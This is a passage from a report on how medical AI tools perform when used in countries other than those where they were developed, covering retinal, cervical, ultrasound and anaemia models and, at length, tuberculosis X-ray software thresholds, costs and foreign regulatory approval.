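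Models that predict childhood anaemia from survey answers had AUCs between 0.58 and 0.69 when tested outside the country they were trained in, which is poor. But models trained and tested within a single country had AUCs of only 0.53 to 0.76, and in Liberia and Sierra Leone no model got above 0.67 even with local training data. Most of the weakness therefore comes from the survey answers, which don't contain enough information to identify anaemic children. A ministry that saw only the cross-country results might blame the foreign data and pay for a local version that would be hardly any better.

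Training on one country was riskier than training on 15. Most pairs of countries gave AUCs between 0.55 and 0.72, but some models trained on countries such as Armenia and Jordan had AUCs as low as 0.40 in other countries. Performance also depended on which country in a pair supplied the training data. Ghana was one of the more useful countries to train on, but also one of the hardest to predict for models trained elsewhere.

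A fetal ultrasound scan depends on finding a few standard views of the fetus, which software can recognise automatically. Lundström-Imanov and Günalp (2026), in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification*, reviewed 78 studies of such software. Only 27 tested it at a centre that had supplied no training data. Accuracy at these outside centres fell by a median of 6.4 percentage points, with the middle half of the falls between 3 and 12 points.

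An outside centre can be in the same city, so this figure may understate the loss between countries. It also covers only the studies that measured this loss. More than half of the 78 studies used one public dataset, or versions of it, from two sites. The software's confidence also became less reliable when the machine, the stage of pregnancy or the image quality changed. In the studies that measured this, the typical gap between the software's confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.08 to 0.17.

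### Eye screening

Diabetic retinopathy is the best case for comparing countries, because researchers have tested the same software, or closely related versions, in several of them. Google trained its model on more than 130,000 retinal photographs from the EyePACS collection and Indian hospitals.

In Thailand, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested a deep learning model on 25,326 stored photographs from the national screening programme. The model's sensitivity was 97%, compared with 74% for the programme's own graders, and its specificity was 96%, compared with 98%. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) then tested the model on patients as they came in to nine primary care sites, and analysed results for 7,651 of them. Measured against the agreed judgement of retina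 specialists, the model detected 91.4% of sight-threatening disease, while the regional specialists who checked each image detected 84.8%. Specificity was about 95% for both. Google paid for part of this study, and several of the researchers had worked on the model.

The largest programme is in India. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports on a random sample of 4,537 patients from about 600,000 screened by the software at Aravind Eye Hospitals and associated clinics in Tamil Nadu. Three American ophthalmologists graded each photograph. For severe disease, the software's sensitivity was 97.0% and its specificity 96.4%. It graded four severe cases as moderate, which was still enough for a referral.

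These results are excellent, with some qualifications. The training images included Indian ones, so this wasn't really a test on an unfamiliar country. The researchers also kept only photographs on which all three graders agreed, which probably removed some of the hardest, and they calculated accuracy only on photographs clear enough to grade.

Researchers in Zambia tested a model trained on retinal photographs from Singapore. *Artificial intelligence for early detection of diabetes mellitus complications via retinal imaging* reports that the model had an AUC of 0.973 for diabetic eye disease that needed a referral and caught 99.4% of sight-threatening cases.

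Another model from Singapore did much worse in India. The Singapore Eye Research Institute developed it on hospital photographs, which trained staff took with table-top cameras after dilating patients' pupils with drops. Zeiss sells the model as VISUHEALTH-AI DR. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* describes a test on 11,199 people with diabetes in 20 regions of India, where field workers went from house to house and used a handheld camera and no drops. The model's sensitivity was 72% and its specificity was 86%.

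*Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* suggests that the problem was the camera rather than the Indian patients. The researchers trained a model on handheld photographs taken by field workers at 20 Indian sites, and it reached a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 96%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because they tested this model on people from the same project that supplied its training data. Still, the result shows that handheld photographs contain enough information to detect the disease if the model was trained on similar ones.

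A small test in Dominica had a result between these. Kemp, Bascaran and colleagues (2023), in *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy*, tested software in the country's own screening programme during one month of 2021. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* reports 77.5% sensitivity and 91.5% specificity among 587 participants.

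### Bad pictures, slow connections and busy nurses

Most of these accuracy figures exclude patients whose images the software rejected. Clinics still have to deal with these patients, and rejected images were the main problem when Google first used its model in Thai clinics.

Thailand had about 200 retina specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images away to be read, which could take ten weeks. A deep learning system was meant to read them in ten minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used the system. They found that the clinics had trouble producing images of the quality it required.

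*Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review, 2020) reports that nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and that the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse could see nothing wrong, and some nurses lost time retaking or editing pictures. The software also ran on distant servers, so every image had to go over the clinic's internet connection. One nurse said patients had been waiting since six in the morning, but "for the first two hours we could only screen 10 patients." Another nurse, who had been screening 1,000 patients on her own, did very well with the software.

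Google and its partners kept working on the system, which has now screened more than 600,000 people, but it still rejected many photographs. In the Indian sample of Brant and colleagues, the software rejected 20.9%, while human graders rejected 13.1%. Its rejection rate was 32.5% for people over 60, compared with 14.9% for younger people. The programme refers anyone whose photograph the software can't read, which in this sample meant 947 patients, compared with 257 whom the software graded as severe or worse. A hospital that used only sensitivity and specificity to plan would have far too few appointments.

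Software can also accept every picture, which is worse. In *Applying an AI Decision Support Device During Cervical Cancer Screening*, Koot, Kabukye and colleagues (2026) studied a device from Manipal, India, in 136 women in Bangladesh and 1,047 in Uganda. All had tested positive for the virus that causes most cervical cancer. A midwife applied acetic acid to the cervix to turn abnormal areas white, then took pictures with an adapted phone. The software then gave a red light (examine further) or a green one.

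Gynaecologists and the device's designers reviewed 285 of the pictures and rejected 38 as blurred, dark, badly framed or otherwise unusable. The device had classified all 38, 20 as red and 18 as green, without showing the midwife any warning. Its results for those women were about as informative as random guesses. Koot and colleagues propose an orange light that requires the user to retake the picture.

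The device also performed poorly on good-quality images. Its developers had trained the software on only 102 images, labelled by a single expert, and reported a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 97% from cross-validation on those same images. In the field, a panel of six gynaecologists judged about 13% of women positive. At that prevalence, the reported sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 83%. The actual value was 20%, compared with 31% for the midwives.

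The device's negative predictive value, the share of green lights that were correct, was 91%, but a device that always showed green would have scored about 87%. Blood, mucus, infections and polyps caused some of the false red lights. The developers had set the device to be cautious. The panel judged pictures, not biopsies, so even the 20% figure measures only agreement with experts.

The midwives also did worse in the field than in a test on stored pictures. They found 80% of the positives in the test but only 62.5% during real examinations (20 of 32 women, so the figure is rough). Koot and colleagues suspect that time pressure and stress caused the drop. If trained people miss this many more positives in a clinic than on a computer screen, a vendor's test on stored pictures probably also overstates how well the software will do in a clinic.

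This device ran entirely on the phone, so it avoided the Thai clinics' internet problem, and the phone's battery kept it working during power cuts. The developers disabled the SIM card and Wi-Fi to protect privacy, so a midwife who wanted a second opinion had to move the pictures to a computer by cable, and sometimes somebody had to travel to a place with electricity and internet. Holding the phone steady while doing the examination was awkward, so a second person usually operated it. The extra staff helped raise the cost of an examination to about $20 in Uganda, compared with under $6 in Bangladesh.

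The benefit of a medical AI can also come from its effect on workflow. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports a randomised trial of eye screening in Rwanda in which some patients got an AI result immediately and others had to wait for a human reading. Among patients who were referred, 51.5% of those with immediate results went to their appointment, compared with 39.6% of those who had to wait. The gain came from speed, so a slow connection could have eliminated it even if the model had been perfect.

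### Agreement with doctors

Articles about medical AI abroad often mention Watson for Oncology, an IBM product that recommended cancer treatments. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) report that its recommendations matched doctors' decisions in 33% of cases in Denmark and in 12% of stomach cancer cases in China. They take both figures from earlier publications and don't give sample sizes or say what counted as a match. It is also unclear whether the US Food and Drug Administration ever cleared Watson for Oncology, so the figures shouldn't be used to judge the value of US clearance.

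Suppose the 12% agreement figure is right and every patient had exactly one correct treatment. Watson and the doctors could then both be right only where they agreed. If the doctors were right 90% of the time, Watson could be right at most 22% of the time (the 12% where they agreed, plus the 10% where the doctors were wrong). But if Watson was right 90% of the time, the same limit would apply to the doctors, so we can't tell from the agreement figure which was more accurate.

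The assumption that each patient has one correct treatment is also doubtful, because two treatments may work equally well, or a hospital may not have the drug that a foreign guideline recommends first. Watson could then have disagreed with nearly every doctor without harming anyone, but still been useless in that hospital. High agreement can also mislead, because the software may be copying the doctors' mistakes. Someone would have to track patients' outcomes to find out whether the advice was good.

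The prostate study also relies on agreement, since no test can confirm a cancer grade the way a culture confirms tuberculosis. But Muhammad Ali and colleagues also measured how closely the pathologists agreed with each other, which shows how much agreement is reasonable to expect. They had the Norwegian specialist re-examine the nine slides on which at least two models had made serious errors. On most of them, the specialist's reading was closer to the models' readings than to those of the two Iraqi pathologists. The Watson figures include no such comparison.

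### What separates the successes from the failures

The table sets out the main tests by the features that seem likeliest to matter.

| Test | Images or data, compared with training | Definition of the label | Accuracy abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate, Iraq | Similar: fresh slides, scanned in Sweden | International grading system | About the same |
| Retina, Thailand | Similar: clinic cameras | International grading system | High |
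| Retina, Indian homes | Different: handheld camera, no drops | Referral needed or not | Much lower |
| Gut, Nepal | Partly unknown: the hospital's saved images | Converted from other categories | Very low |
| Cervix, Bangladesh and Uganda | Different: taken during busy examinations | One expert in training, a panel of six in the field | Very low |
| Anaemia, 16 countries | Same survey questions | Same blood test | Poor, but nearly as poor at home |

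Equipment is the best-supported explanation, because in a few cases, such as the two models for handheld retinal photographs, researchers changed the machine and little else. In the ultrasound review, accuracy was 0.95 on images from one manufacturer's machines and 0.90 on images from several. The Iraqi slides are counter-evidence, because a cheap scanner did nearly as well as two expensive ones. Performance presumably depends on whether the image keeps the details that the model uses, and a machine's price is a poor guide to that.

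Shared definitions probably help too. Pathologists in Erbil and Stockholm use the same system for grading prostate cancer, and the main Iraqi reader is also an examiner for Britain's Royal College of Pathologists. Nobody has tested this factor on its own. A test would involve relabelling one set of images under two conventions and scoring the same model against both, which would be fairly inexpensive for the endoscopy images.

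Prostate cancer and retinopathy plausibly look the same everywhere, because the damage is visible in the image. Diet, infection and poverty contribute to anaemia in different proportions in each country, so the same survey answers can indicate different risks. The anaemia models still lost only a little accuracy abroad, but they were not good models, despite having standard inputs and a reliable label.

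None of these tests shows that a change of patients alone caused a large failure, because every such failure also involved a different camera, a converted label or a tiny training set. Muhammad Ali and colleagues go further, saying their results challenge the assumption that models are inevitably biased against populations missing from their training data. Results from one hospital's slides can show that such bias isn't inevitable, but a ministry can't use them to predict what will happen with another disease in another country.

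### How far to trust the pattern

The results of half a dozen tests can fit many explanations. The features in the table also tend to occur together, because well-funded teams tend to have large training sets, good cameras, international labels and experienced partners. The prostate models were trained on 51,247 slides and the cervical device on 102 pictures, and that difference alone might explain why the prostate models worked and the cervical device didn't.

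The published tests are also not a random sample. If ten of 20 tests abroad succeed, and researchers publish eight of the successes but only two of the failures, readers see a success rate of 80% when the true rate is 50%. Nobody knows the real proportions for medical AI, but there is reason to worry. Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only 34 of 1,357 AI devices on the American market to a registered trial. Companies sponsored 32 of those trials, 23 took place only in the United States, and only 12 devices had posted results.

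Vendors also choose where to test. Google's figures for India come from its largest partner, an eye hospital group whose staff had helped to develop and test the model. The company sampled photographs from every site that used the software, but Brant and colleagues report only this partner's results. The software may have done just as well at the other sites, but one would expect more problems at a clinic with less experienced photographers, which is the kind a ministry is likely to run.

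Some of the bias may run in the opposite direction. A team that publishes a new dataset from a neglected region has a reason to show that existing models fail on it, because those failures justify the dataset. Oli and colleagues ran a hard test, using converted labels and ordinary research networks that no vendor would have tried to sell in Nepal.

A ministry should therefore ask first about the camera, the definition of the label, and the share of pictures the software refuses. It should be suspicious of a product if any of these differs from the training conditions. Even a product that matches on all three needs a local test, because only a few models in this literature have matched that well, mostly in places their developers had picked.

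## Tuberculosis X-ray software across countries

Ministries have better evidence on tuberculosis software than on most other imported medical AI. Independent researchers in the kind of country that buys this software have run several commercial computer-aided detection products on the same X-rays and compared the scores with sputum tests. Many of the products are fairly good at ranking patients by how likely they are to have tuberculosis. Choosing the score that counts as positive is harder, because a threshold that works in one country can miss more than a third of the cases in another.

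### Twelve products in South Africa

Qin and colleagues used X-rays from South Africa's 2017 to 2019 national survey. Survey teams screened 35,191 people and asked for sputum from the 9,066 who had symptoms or whose X-ray looked abnormal to a physician. From the usable records, the researchers took all 258 people with tuberculosis confirmed by a positive culture or Xpert test, and a random 516 without it. Ten of the 13 companies they invited took part, and two more asked to join. The developers played no part in running the software.

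| Product | Cut-off giving about 90% sensitivity | Specificity at that cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Lunit | 0.07 | 67.7% |
| Nexus | 0.48 | 67.1% |
| JF CXR-2 | 0.23 | 62.7% |
| qXR | 0.18 | 62.3% |
| ChestEye | 0.08 | 61.3% |
| Xvision | 0.11 | 58.6% |
| CAD4TB | 3 (out of 100) | 55.7% |
| InferRead | 0.26 | 54.9% |
| Genki | 0.02 | 54.5% |
| TiSepX-TB | 0.18 | 48.0% |
| XrayAME | 0.02 (88.4% sensitivity) | 36.9% |
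| RADIFY | 0.02 (82.6% sensitivity) | 32.5% |

AUCs ranged from 0.902 for Lunit to below 0.8 for the last three products in the table. None of the 12 met the target of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. Lunit and Nexus came close and might meet it, since the confidence intervals for their specificity extended to 71.7% and 71.2%. RADIFY did worst although its developer is South African, so buying from a local company doesn't guarantee accuracy on local patients.

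How the researchers chose their sample affects these figures. A third of the people in it had tuberculosis, so it can't directly show what share of flagged people would have the disease in a real programme. People with no symptoms and a clear X-ray had never given sputum, so they couldn't enter the study. Some of them probably had tuberculosis that the software would also have missed, which makes its sensitivity look too high.

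Qin and colleagues think their specificity figures are too high as well, but this is doubtful, since Sung and colleagues found a higher specificity in Uganda when they included people with clear lungs. The sampling may also explain the odd result that specificity was higher in people with symptoms than in people without. People without symptoms could enter the study only if a physician had thought their X-ray looked abnormal.

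Small differences between products in the table mean little, because the study had fewer than the 291 cases needed to compare 12 products properly. The table also isn't a current ranking, because it covers particular versions and the software has since changed. The study used version 3 of qXR, for example, and researchers in Peru have tested version 4. *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* found CAD4TB version 7 significantly more accurate than version 6 in South Africa and Lesotho, with different thresholds for the two versions.

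### A threshold from another study

In an earlier evaluation of CAD4TB version 7, a cut-off of 50 gave 90% sensitivity. When Qin and colleagues used the same version and cut-off in South Africa, the software found only 64.0% of the cases. They had to lower the cut-off to 3 to find about 90%.

Suppose that a programme screens 9,000 people, of whom 2%, or 180, have tuberculosis. Qin and colleagues modelled a population like this, made up of people with symptoms or an abnormal X-ray. Their figures give:

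| CAD4TB cut-off | Cases found | Cases missed | Healthy people flagged, out of 8,820 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 115 | 65 | fewer than 2,205 |
| 12 | 146 | 34 | about 2,590 |
| 3 | 162 | 18 | about 3,910 |

The study doesn't report the specificity at a cut-off of 50, but three quarters of the people without tuberculosis scored 18 or less, so that cut-off would flag fewer than a quarter of them.

If the programme lowers the cut-off from 50 to 3, it finds 47 more people with tuberculosis and sends at least 1,700 more healthy people for a sputum test. Lowering it from 12 to 3 takes about 1,330 extra tests to find 16 more cases, or 83 tests for each. If the programme can do only about 2,700 tests in total, it should use a cut-off of 12, which will miss 34 people.

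A programme that copied the cut-off of 50 would have trouble noticing its mistake. People who score below the cut-off usually don't get a sputum test, so the 65 missed cases wouldn't appear in its records. The software would seem to be working well, because it would flag fewer people and a larger share of them would have tuberculosis.

Other products have the same problem as CAD4TB. An earlier study reported cut-offs that gave the same versions of three products more than 95% sensitivity each. In South Africa, those cut-offs gave a sensitivity of 83% for qXR, 76% for InferRead and 66% for CAD4TB. The patients in the earlier study were very different, as 72% were 55 or older and fewer than 1% had HIV.

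Thresholds don't transfer between products either. Some manufacturers recommend the midpoint of the scale, 0.5. At that setting in South Africa, Nexus detected 89.1% of cases and Lunit 80.2%, while ChestEye and XrayAME detected fewer than half. A country that used the same threshold for two products could therefore miss many more cases with one than with the other.

### Why the ranking can survive

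CAD4TB still had an AUC of about 0.85 in South Africa. Lower scores don't reduce the AUC as long as sick patients still rank above healthy ones, as in this invented example with eight patients in each of two countries:

| | Scores of sick patients | Scores of healthy patients |
|---|---|---|
| First country | 90, 80, 60, 52 | 55, 30, 20, 10 |
| Second country | 70, 45, 20, 8 | 10, 3, 2, 1 |

Pairing each sick patient with each healthy one gives 16 pairs per country. The sick patient has the higher score in 15 of them, so the AUC is 0.94 in both countries. A cut-off of 50 finds all four sick patients in the first country but only one in the second. Lowering the cut-off to 7 in the second country finds all four with one false alarm, the same result as in the first. The scores separate sick from healthy patients equally well in both countries, and only the cut-off was wrong for the second.

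Scores could fall like this if the patients have milder disease. In the South African survey, 57% of the people with tuberculosis reported no symptoms, and a quarter of them scored 27 or less on CAD4TB. In Jakarta, *Beyond accuracy* found that CAD4TB was slightly less sensitive in patients whose sputum showed no bacteria under a microscope, who tend to have less advanced disease. A sick person with a small shadow can still score higher than a healthy person with clear lungs, but both scores may be below 50.

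Image format can also shift the scores. Many clinics still print X-rays on film. In *Bridging the analog divide*, Codlin, Dao and colleagues (2026) tested whether Genki could read phone photographs of these films. They used 1,466 images from screening events in Ho Chi Minh City, including 58 from people with tuberculosis. The median score barely changed for people with tuberculosis, but for people without it, the median rose from 0.01 to 0.03 and the upper quartile from 0.05 to 0.15.

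The AUC was 0.94 for the digital files and 0.92 for the photographs, which isn't a significant difference. But with the cut-offs set to find 91.4% of cases, specificity was 89.3% for the digital files and 81.1% for the photographs. The photographs therefore produced about 115 more false alarms among the 1,408 people without tuberculosis.

Codlin and colleagues took their photographs in a dark room with a tripod and a light box, so a busy clinic might get worse results. Their specificity figures may also be too high because they counted patients as healthy without a sputum test if a radiologist and a rival product had both classified the image as normal.

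### How low to go

Sung and colleagues' results from Uganda show that as the threshold falls, many more people must be tested to find each extra case. At the manufacturer's cut-off of 0.5, qXR had an estimated sensitivity of 79.1% and flagged 5.4% of the people screened. At 0.1, its estimated sensitivity was 89.9%, but it flagged about 17%. Roughly one in four people who scored 0.9 or more and were tested or asked for sputum had tuberculosis. The researchers found only 17 cases among 2,166 people with scores between 0.1 and 0.2, or one for every 127.

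The right cut-off depends on how many sputum tests a programme has. A programme with plenty might choose 0.1, while one that is short of them would find more cases by using 0.5 and screening people in another village.

### Seven countries and what local thresholds repaired

*A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (Worodria, Castro and colleagues, 2026) covers the most countries of any comparison. It included 3,901 adults who had gone to outpatient clinics in India, Madagascar, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda and Vietnam after coughing for at least two weeks. The researchers tested RADIFY and the six products that WHO now recommends.

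With each product set to find 90% of cases, specificity ranged from 30.9% to 73.5%. CAD4TB had the highest specificity, and qXR and Lunit's product also reached the 70% target. CAD4TB had ranked only seventh on the same measure in the South African survey, so a ministry shouldn't choose a product based on a single study's ranking.

Accuracy varied between countries and between groups of patients. Setting a separate threshold for each population reduced the differences, but not for people with HIV, people aged 50 or over, or people who had had tuberculosis before.

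The South African results for qXR show why a new threshold may not be enough. To find 90% of cases, qXR needed a threshold of 0.14 in people who had never had tuberculosis and 0.34 in people who had. At these thresholds, specificity was still 66.2% in the first group and 33.0% in the second. Old scars can look like active disease, so some healthy people score higher than some sick ones, and changing the threshold can't change that order.

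A Zambian evaluation of InferRead has examples of both kinds of difference. Somwe and colleagues needed a cut-off of 0.12 to find 90.3% of cases in Lusaka, compared with 0.26 for about the same sensitivity in South Africa. The AUC was 0.81, and specificity was only 39.2%. At that cut-off the software gave these results:

| Group in Lusaka | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 92.1% | 33.6% | 0.80 |
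| Women | 85.3% | 47.9% | 0.81 |
| People with HIV | 88.9% | 36.6% | 0.77 |
| People with past tuberculosis | 91.4% | 18.9% | 0.71 |

InferRead distinguished people with tuberculosis from those without it about equally well in men and women, so a lower cut-off for women and a higher one for men would probably remove most of the gap. Changing the cut-off can't do this for people with past tuberculosis, because the software's AUC is much lower for them. It flagged about 370 of the 449 people in that group for a sputum test, and five of the 79 it didn't flag had tuberculosis. A clinic might do better to test everyone who has had the disease before.

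The evidence on HIV is weaker. In Lusaka, the AUC did not differ significantly between people with and without HIV, which agrees with the South African study. Worodria and colleagues found that separate thresholds did not help people with HIV, which is a reason to keep checking this group, especially where it is a large share of patients.

Setting separate thresholds by age and sex improves accuracy only slightly. Sung and colleagues estimated that a 2% chance of testing positive corresponded to a score of 0.47 for Ugandan men under 40 and 0.89 for Ugandan women aged 40 and over. Despite this large difference, separate thresholds raised sensitivity only from 75.0% to 76.9% at the same specificity. A programme with limited staff could reasonably use one threshold for everybody, at least at first.

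### The same product in different places

The table below compares five products, each at the cut-off that gave about 90% sensitivity in that study. It also draws on three other evaluations. *Evaluation of C-Reactive Protein and Computer-Aided Analysis of Chest X-rays* covered 1,392 patients with symptoms at health facilities in Lesotho and South Africa. *Accuracy of digital chest x-ray analysis with artificial intelligence software* covered patients admitted to a hospital in Lima. *Diagnostic accuracy of three computer-aided detection systems for detecting pulmonary tuberculosis* (Gelaw, Kik and colleagues, 2023) used X-rays of migrants to the United States from 18 countries.

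| Product | Patients | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| qXR | Community screening, Uganda | 83.6% |
| qXR | Survey, South Africa | 62.3% |
| qXR | Hospital patients with a cough or risk factors, Lima | 32% |
| CAD4TB | Outpatients with a long cough, seven countries | 73.5% |
| CAD4TB | Patients with symptoms, Lesotho and South Africa | 68.2% |
| CAD4TB | Survey, South Africa | 55.7% |
| Genki | Community screening, Vietnam | 89.3% |
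| Genki | Survey, South Africa | 54.5% |
| InferRead | Survey, South Africa | 54.9% |
| InferRead | Mostly people with symptoms, Zambia | 39.2% |
| Lunit | Survey, South Africa | 67.7% |
| Lunit | Migrants, 18 countries | 54.5% |

Some of these differences come from software versions and reference standards, but the choice of patients matters a great deal. In Lima, qXR detected dense patches in the lungs of 81% of one group of patients, so it is hardly surprising that it flagged most of the people without tuberculosis. Among patients at the same hospital who had no cough or risk factors, its specificity was over 90%. (Only one patient in that group tested positive, so the study can't show how sensitive the software was there.)

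The migrant study shows that the choice of reference standard can change how products rank. Measured against sputum results, mainly cultures, Lunit had an AUC of 0.85, qXR 0.75 and CAD4TB 0.71. Measured against radiologists' readings, CAD4TB and Lunit tied at 0.87, with qXR at 0.81. Competing vendors could therefore truthfully describe CAD4TB as joint first or as last, depending on which standard they cited.

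The sputum comparison was also unusually hard. Migrants mostly gave sputum because their X-ray looked suspicious, and about 85% of those without tuberculosis had an X-ray suggesting active or old disease. The expert radiologists found 98.3% of the cases in this group, but their specificity was only 13.7%. The comparison used older versions of qXR and CAD4TB, so the exact figures matter less than the change in ranking.

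### Whether patients benefited

Finding more people with tuberculosis doesn't necessarily make patients healthier. The PROSPECT trial in Blantyre, Malawi, tested whether screening with CAD improved patients' health. MacPherson, Webb and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-aided X-ray screening for tuberculosis and HIV testing among adults with cough*, randomly assigned 1,462 adults at one clinic to three groups. The first group got the clinic's usual care. The second was also offered HIV testing and help starting HIV treatment. The third was offered the same HIV service and an X-ray scored by CAD4TB version 5, with an Xpert test for anyone who scored 45 or more.

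| | Usual care | HIV testing | HIV testing and CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 473 | 492 | 497 |
| Started tuberculosis treatment within 56 days | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Median days until treatment | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| Undiagnosed or untreated tuberculosis at day 56 | 2 of 382 | 4 of 414 | 2 of 410 |
| Died | 3 of 420 | 3 of 450 | 4 of 450 |

People in the CAD group started treatment at 2.86 times the rate of those in usual care (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 7.87). This is good evidence that the whole package sped up treatment, but weaker evidence for the software, because the CAD group also got HIV testing. The CAD group's rate was 1.89 times that of the group that got HIV testing alone (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 4.46), so the X-rays may have made no difference.

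Deaths and undiagnosed tuberculosis were about the same in all three groups. Quality of life at day 56 was slightly better in both intervention groups than in usual care, but no better with the X-ray than without it.

The trial was too small to rule out a benefit. MacPherson and colleagues had expected 17% of patients to start tuberculosis treatment, but only about 2% did, or 28 people in the whole trial. They suspect that tuberculosis had become rarer in Blantyre as HIV treatment and other programmes expanded.

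The threshold was also a problem. The researchers chose 45 after pilot studies and discussions with the developer, and 68% of the people who had an X-ray scored 45 or higher. Of the 279 who then completed an Xpert test, 12 had tuberculosis. The software therefore saved few sputum tests. In South Africa, by contrast, a similar threshold on a later version was far too high.

There is still little evidence from other trials. Burke, Nyirenda and colleagues (2022), in *Enhanced tuberculosis screening using computer‐aided X‐ray diagnosis*, describe a second randomised trial in Malawi, designed to test whether CAD and a sensitive urine test could reduce deaths among hospital patients with HIV. The trial combined the two tests, so its overall result can't be credited to CAD alone. Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, reviewed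 the field and concluded that evidence on outcomes such as survival and cure remains limited.

### The dispute over cost

PROSPECT also provides the best-known evidence that CAD is poor value. Adding HIV testing to usual care cost $3.58 per person, while adding both HIV testing and CAD cost $19.92. MacPherson and colleagues found that both packages gained about 0.004 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) per person, where one QALY is a year in full health. The X-rays therefore added about $16 per person with no measurable health gain.

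HIV testing alone cost $901 per QALY, and the package with CAD cost $4,620. The highest limit the researchers used was $1,200 per QALY, three times Malawi's annual income per person. HIV testing had an 84% chance of meeting that limit, and the CAD package had a 0% chance. Even if X-rays had cost $5 each, about half the actual price, the package would still have cost $3,600 per QALY.

However, the trial counted costs and benefits over only eight weeks. Someone cured of tuberculosis may live for decades longer and avoid infecting other people, and the calculation could include almost none of these benefits. PROSPECT therefore can't show that CAD is poor value over a lifetime. But the later benefits may not be large, since the trial didn't find fewer undiagnosed cases in the CAD group.

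The other early studies disagree, partly because they compared CAD with different things. *Implementation costs and cost-effectiveness of ultraportable chest X-ray with artificial intelligence* (Garg, John and colleagues, 2025) summarises several of them. In three Brazilian prisons, screening with an old version of CAD4TB cost more and found fewer cases than giving an Xpert test to everyone who could produce sputum. A model based on clinic patients found that using CAD to decide who got Xpert reduced testing costs substantially. A model from Pakistan found that, at national scale, software would read X-rays more cheaply than people, but this finding is useful only to a country that has already decided to take the X-rays.

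Garg, John and colleagues' own data come from 66 screening camps for nomadic communities in northeast Nigeria. Teams asked 5,297 people about symptoms, took X-rays with a portable machine and scored them with qXR. They requested sputum from anyone with a symptom or a score of at least 0.30. The researchers could then calculate what each of five rules would have found and cost:

| Who gets a sputum test | Tests | Cases found | Total cost | Cost per case |
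|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cough for two weeks or more | 394 | 34 | $40,740 | $1,198 |
| Any symptom | 906 | 77 | $48,939 | $636 |
| Score of at least 0.50 | 424 | 76 | $56,589 | $745 |
| Score of at least 0.30 | 738 | 81 | $61,424 | $758 |
| Score of at least 0.30, or any symptom | 1,021 | 85 | $65,704 | $773 |

The paper concludes that CAD beats "traditional symptom screening" on cost per case, but this holds only when the symptom screening asks about a long cough, not when it asks about any symptom. Compared with asking about a long cough, X-rays with CAD found more than twice as many cases at a much lower cost per case. Compared with asking about any symptom, X-rays with a qXR cut-off of 0.50 found one fewer case and cost $7,650 more. Using X-rays and symptoms together found eight more cases than symptoms alone, at about $2,100 for each extra case.

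Missing sputum samples complicate the comparison. Of the 3,083 people with a symptom, 906 had a test and 2,177 did not, often because they couldn't produce a usable sample. Testing the rest would have cost about $30,000 more at the study's prices. If those tests had found no more cases, symptom screening would have cost more than $1,000 per case. They probably would have found some, because four of the 283 people with symptoms and low scores who were tested had tuberculosis. At that rate, the missing tests would have found about 30 more cases, and symptom screening would have cost roughly $740 per case, close to the cost with CAD. But that rate is based on only four cases, far too few to settle the comparison.

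The threshold also affects costs. An Xpert cartridge cost $11.33 in Nigeria. At that price, lowering the CAD4TB cut-off from 12 to 3 in the South African example would cost about $940 in cartridges for each extra case found, excluding staff pay for collecting and processing the sputum.

Each case also costs more if the X-ray machine sits idle between campaigns. The Nigerian team paid $75,000 for the machine and $9,000 for the software licence. Spreading the equipment cost over ten years instead of five reduced X-rays' share of the total cost from about 15% to about 9%.

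The share of people with tuberculosis who have no symptoms may matter most, because a symptom questionnaire can't find them. In the Nigerian camps it was only about 10%, perhaps because nomadic people have little access to care and were already quite ill. Garg, John and colleagues modelled adding cases without symptoms while keeping everything else the same. At a share of about 30%, a qXR cut-off of 0.30 cost no more per case than asking about any symptom. Nigeria's national survey had found a share of 36%, so the same software could be poor value in the camps and good value in the general population.

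## What foreign approval and WHO assessment establish

No ministry can repeat the studies in the previous sections for every product it buys, so most begin with somebody else's judgement. In what is called reliance, a regulator uses another authority's assessment to reach its own decision. This saves a lot of work, because twenty countries don't each need to inspect the same software company. But the importing regulator is still responsible for the decision, and the foreign assessment covers only part of what it has to decide.

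### How reliance works

Suppose that the vendor of the tuberculosis software has both a US clearance and a European certificate.

Most AI devices reach the American market through a route called 510(k). Abulibdeh and colleagues explain that the vendor must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) "substantial equivalence" to a device already on sale, which takes some testing but not necessarily a new trial in patients. The FDA may have cleared that older device by comparing it with a still older one, so a product's clearance can rest on a long series of comparisons in which nobody measured whether patients did better. Two other routes require more evidence. De Novo, for new kinds of device, requires the vendor to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently. Premarket Approval, for the riskiest devices, requires clinical evidence of both. Brochures often use "FDA-approved" loosely,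 so the ministry should ask which route the product took.

A CE mark indicates that a product conforms to European rules. For all but the lowest-risk devices, a notified body (a government-designated organisation) checks the maker's quality system and technical documents before it issues a certificate. The documents include a clinical evaluation, but this can be based on stored images and published studies from wherever the maker had data.

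The importing regulator usually receives the certificate, the instructions for use, any public summary and whatever test results the vendor attaches. It seldom sees the foreign assessor's full report. With those papers, an official can work through five steps:

1. Ask the body that issued the certificate whether it is genuine and still in force.
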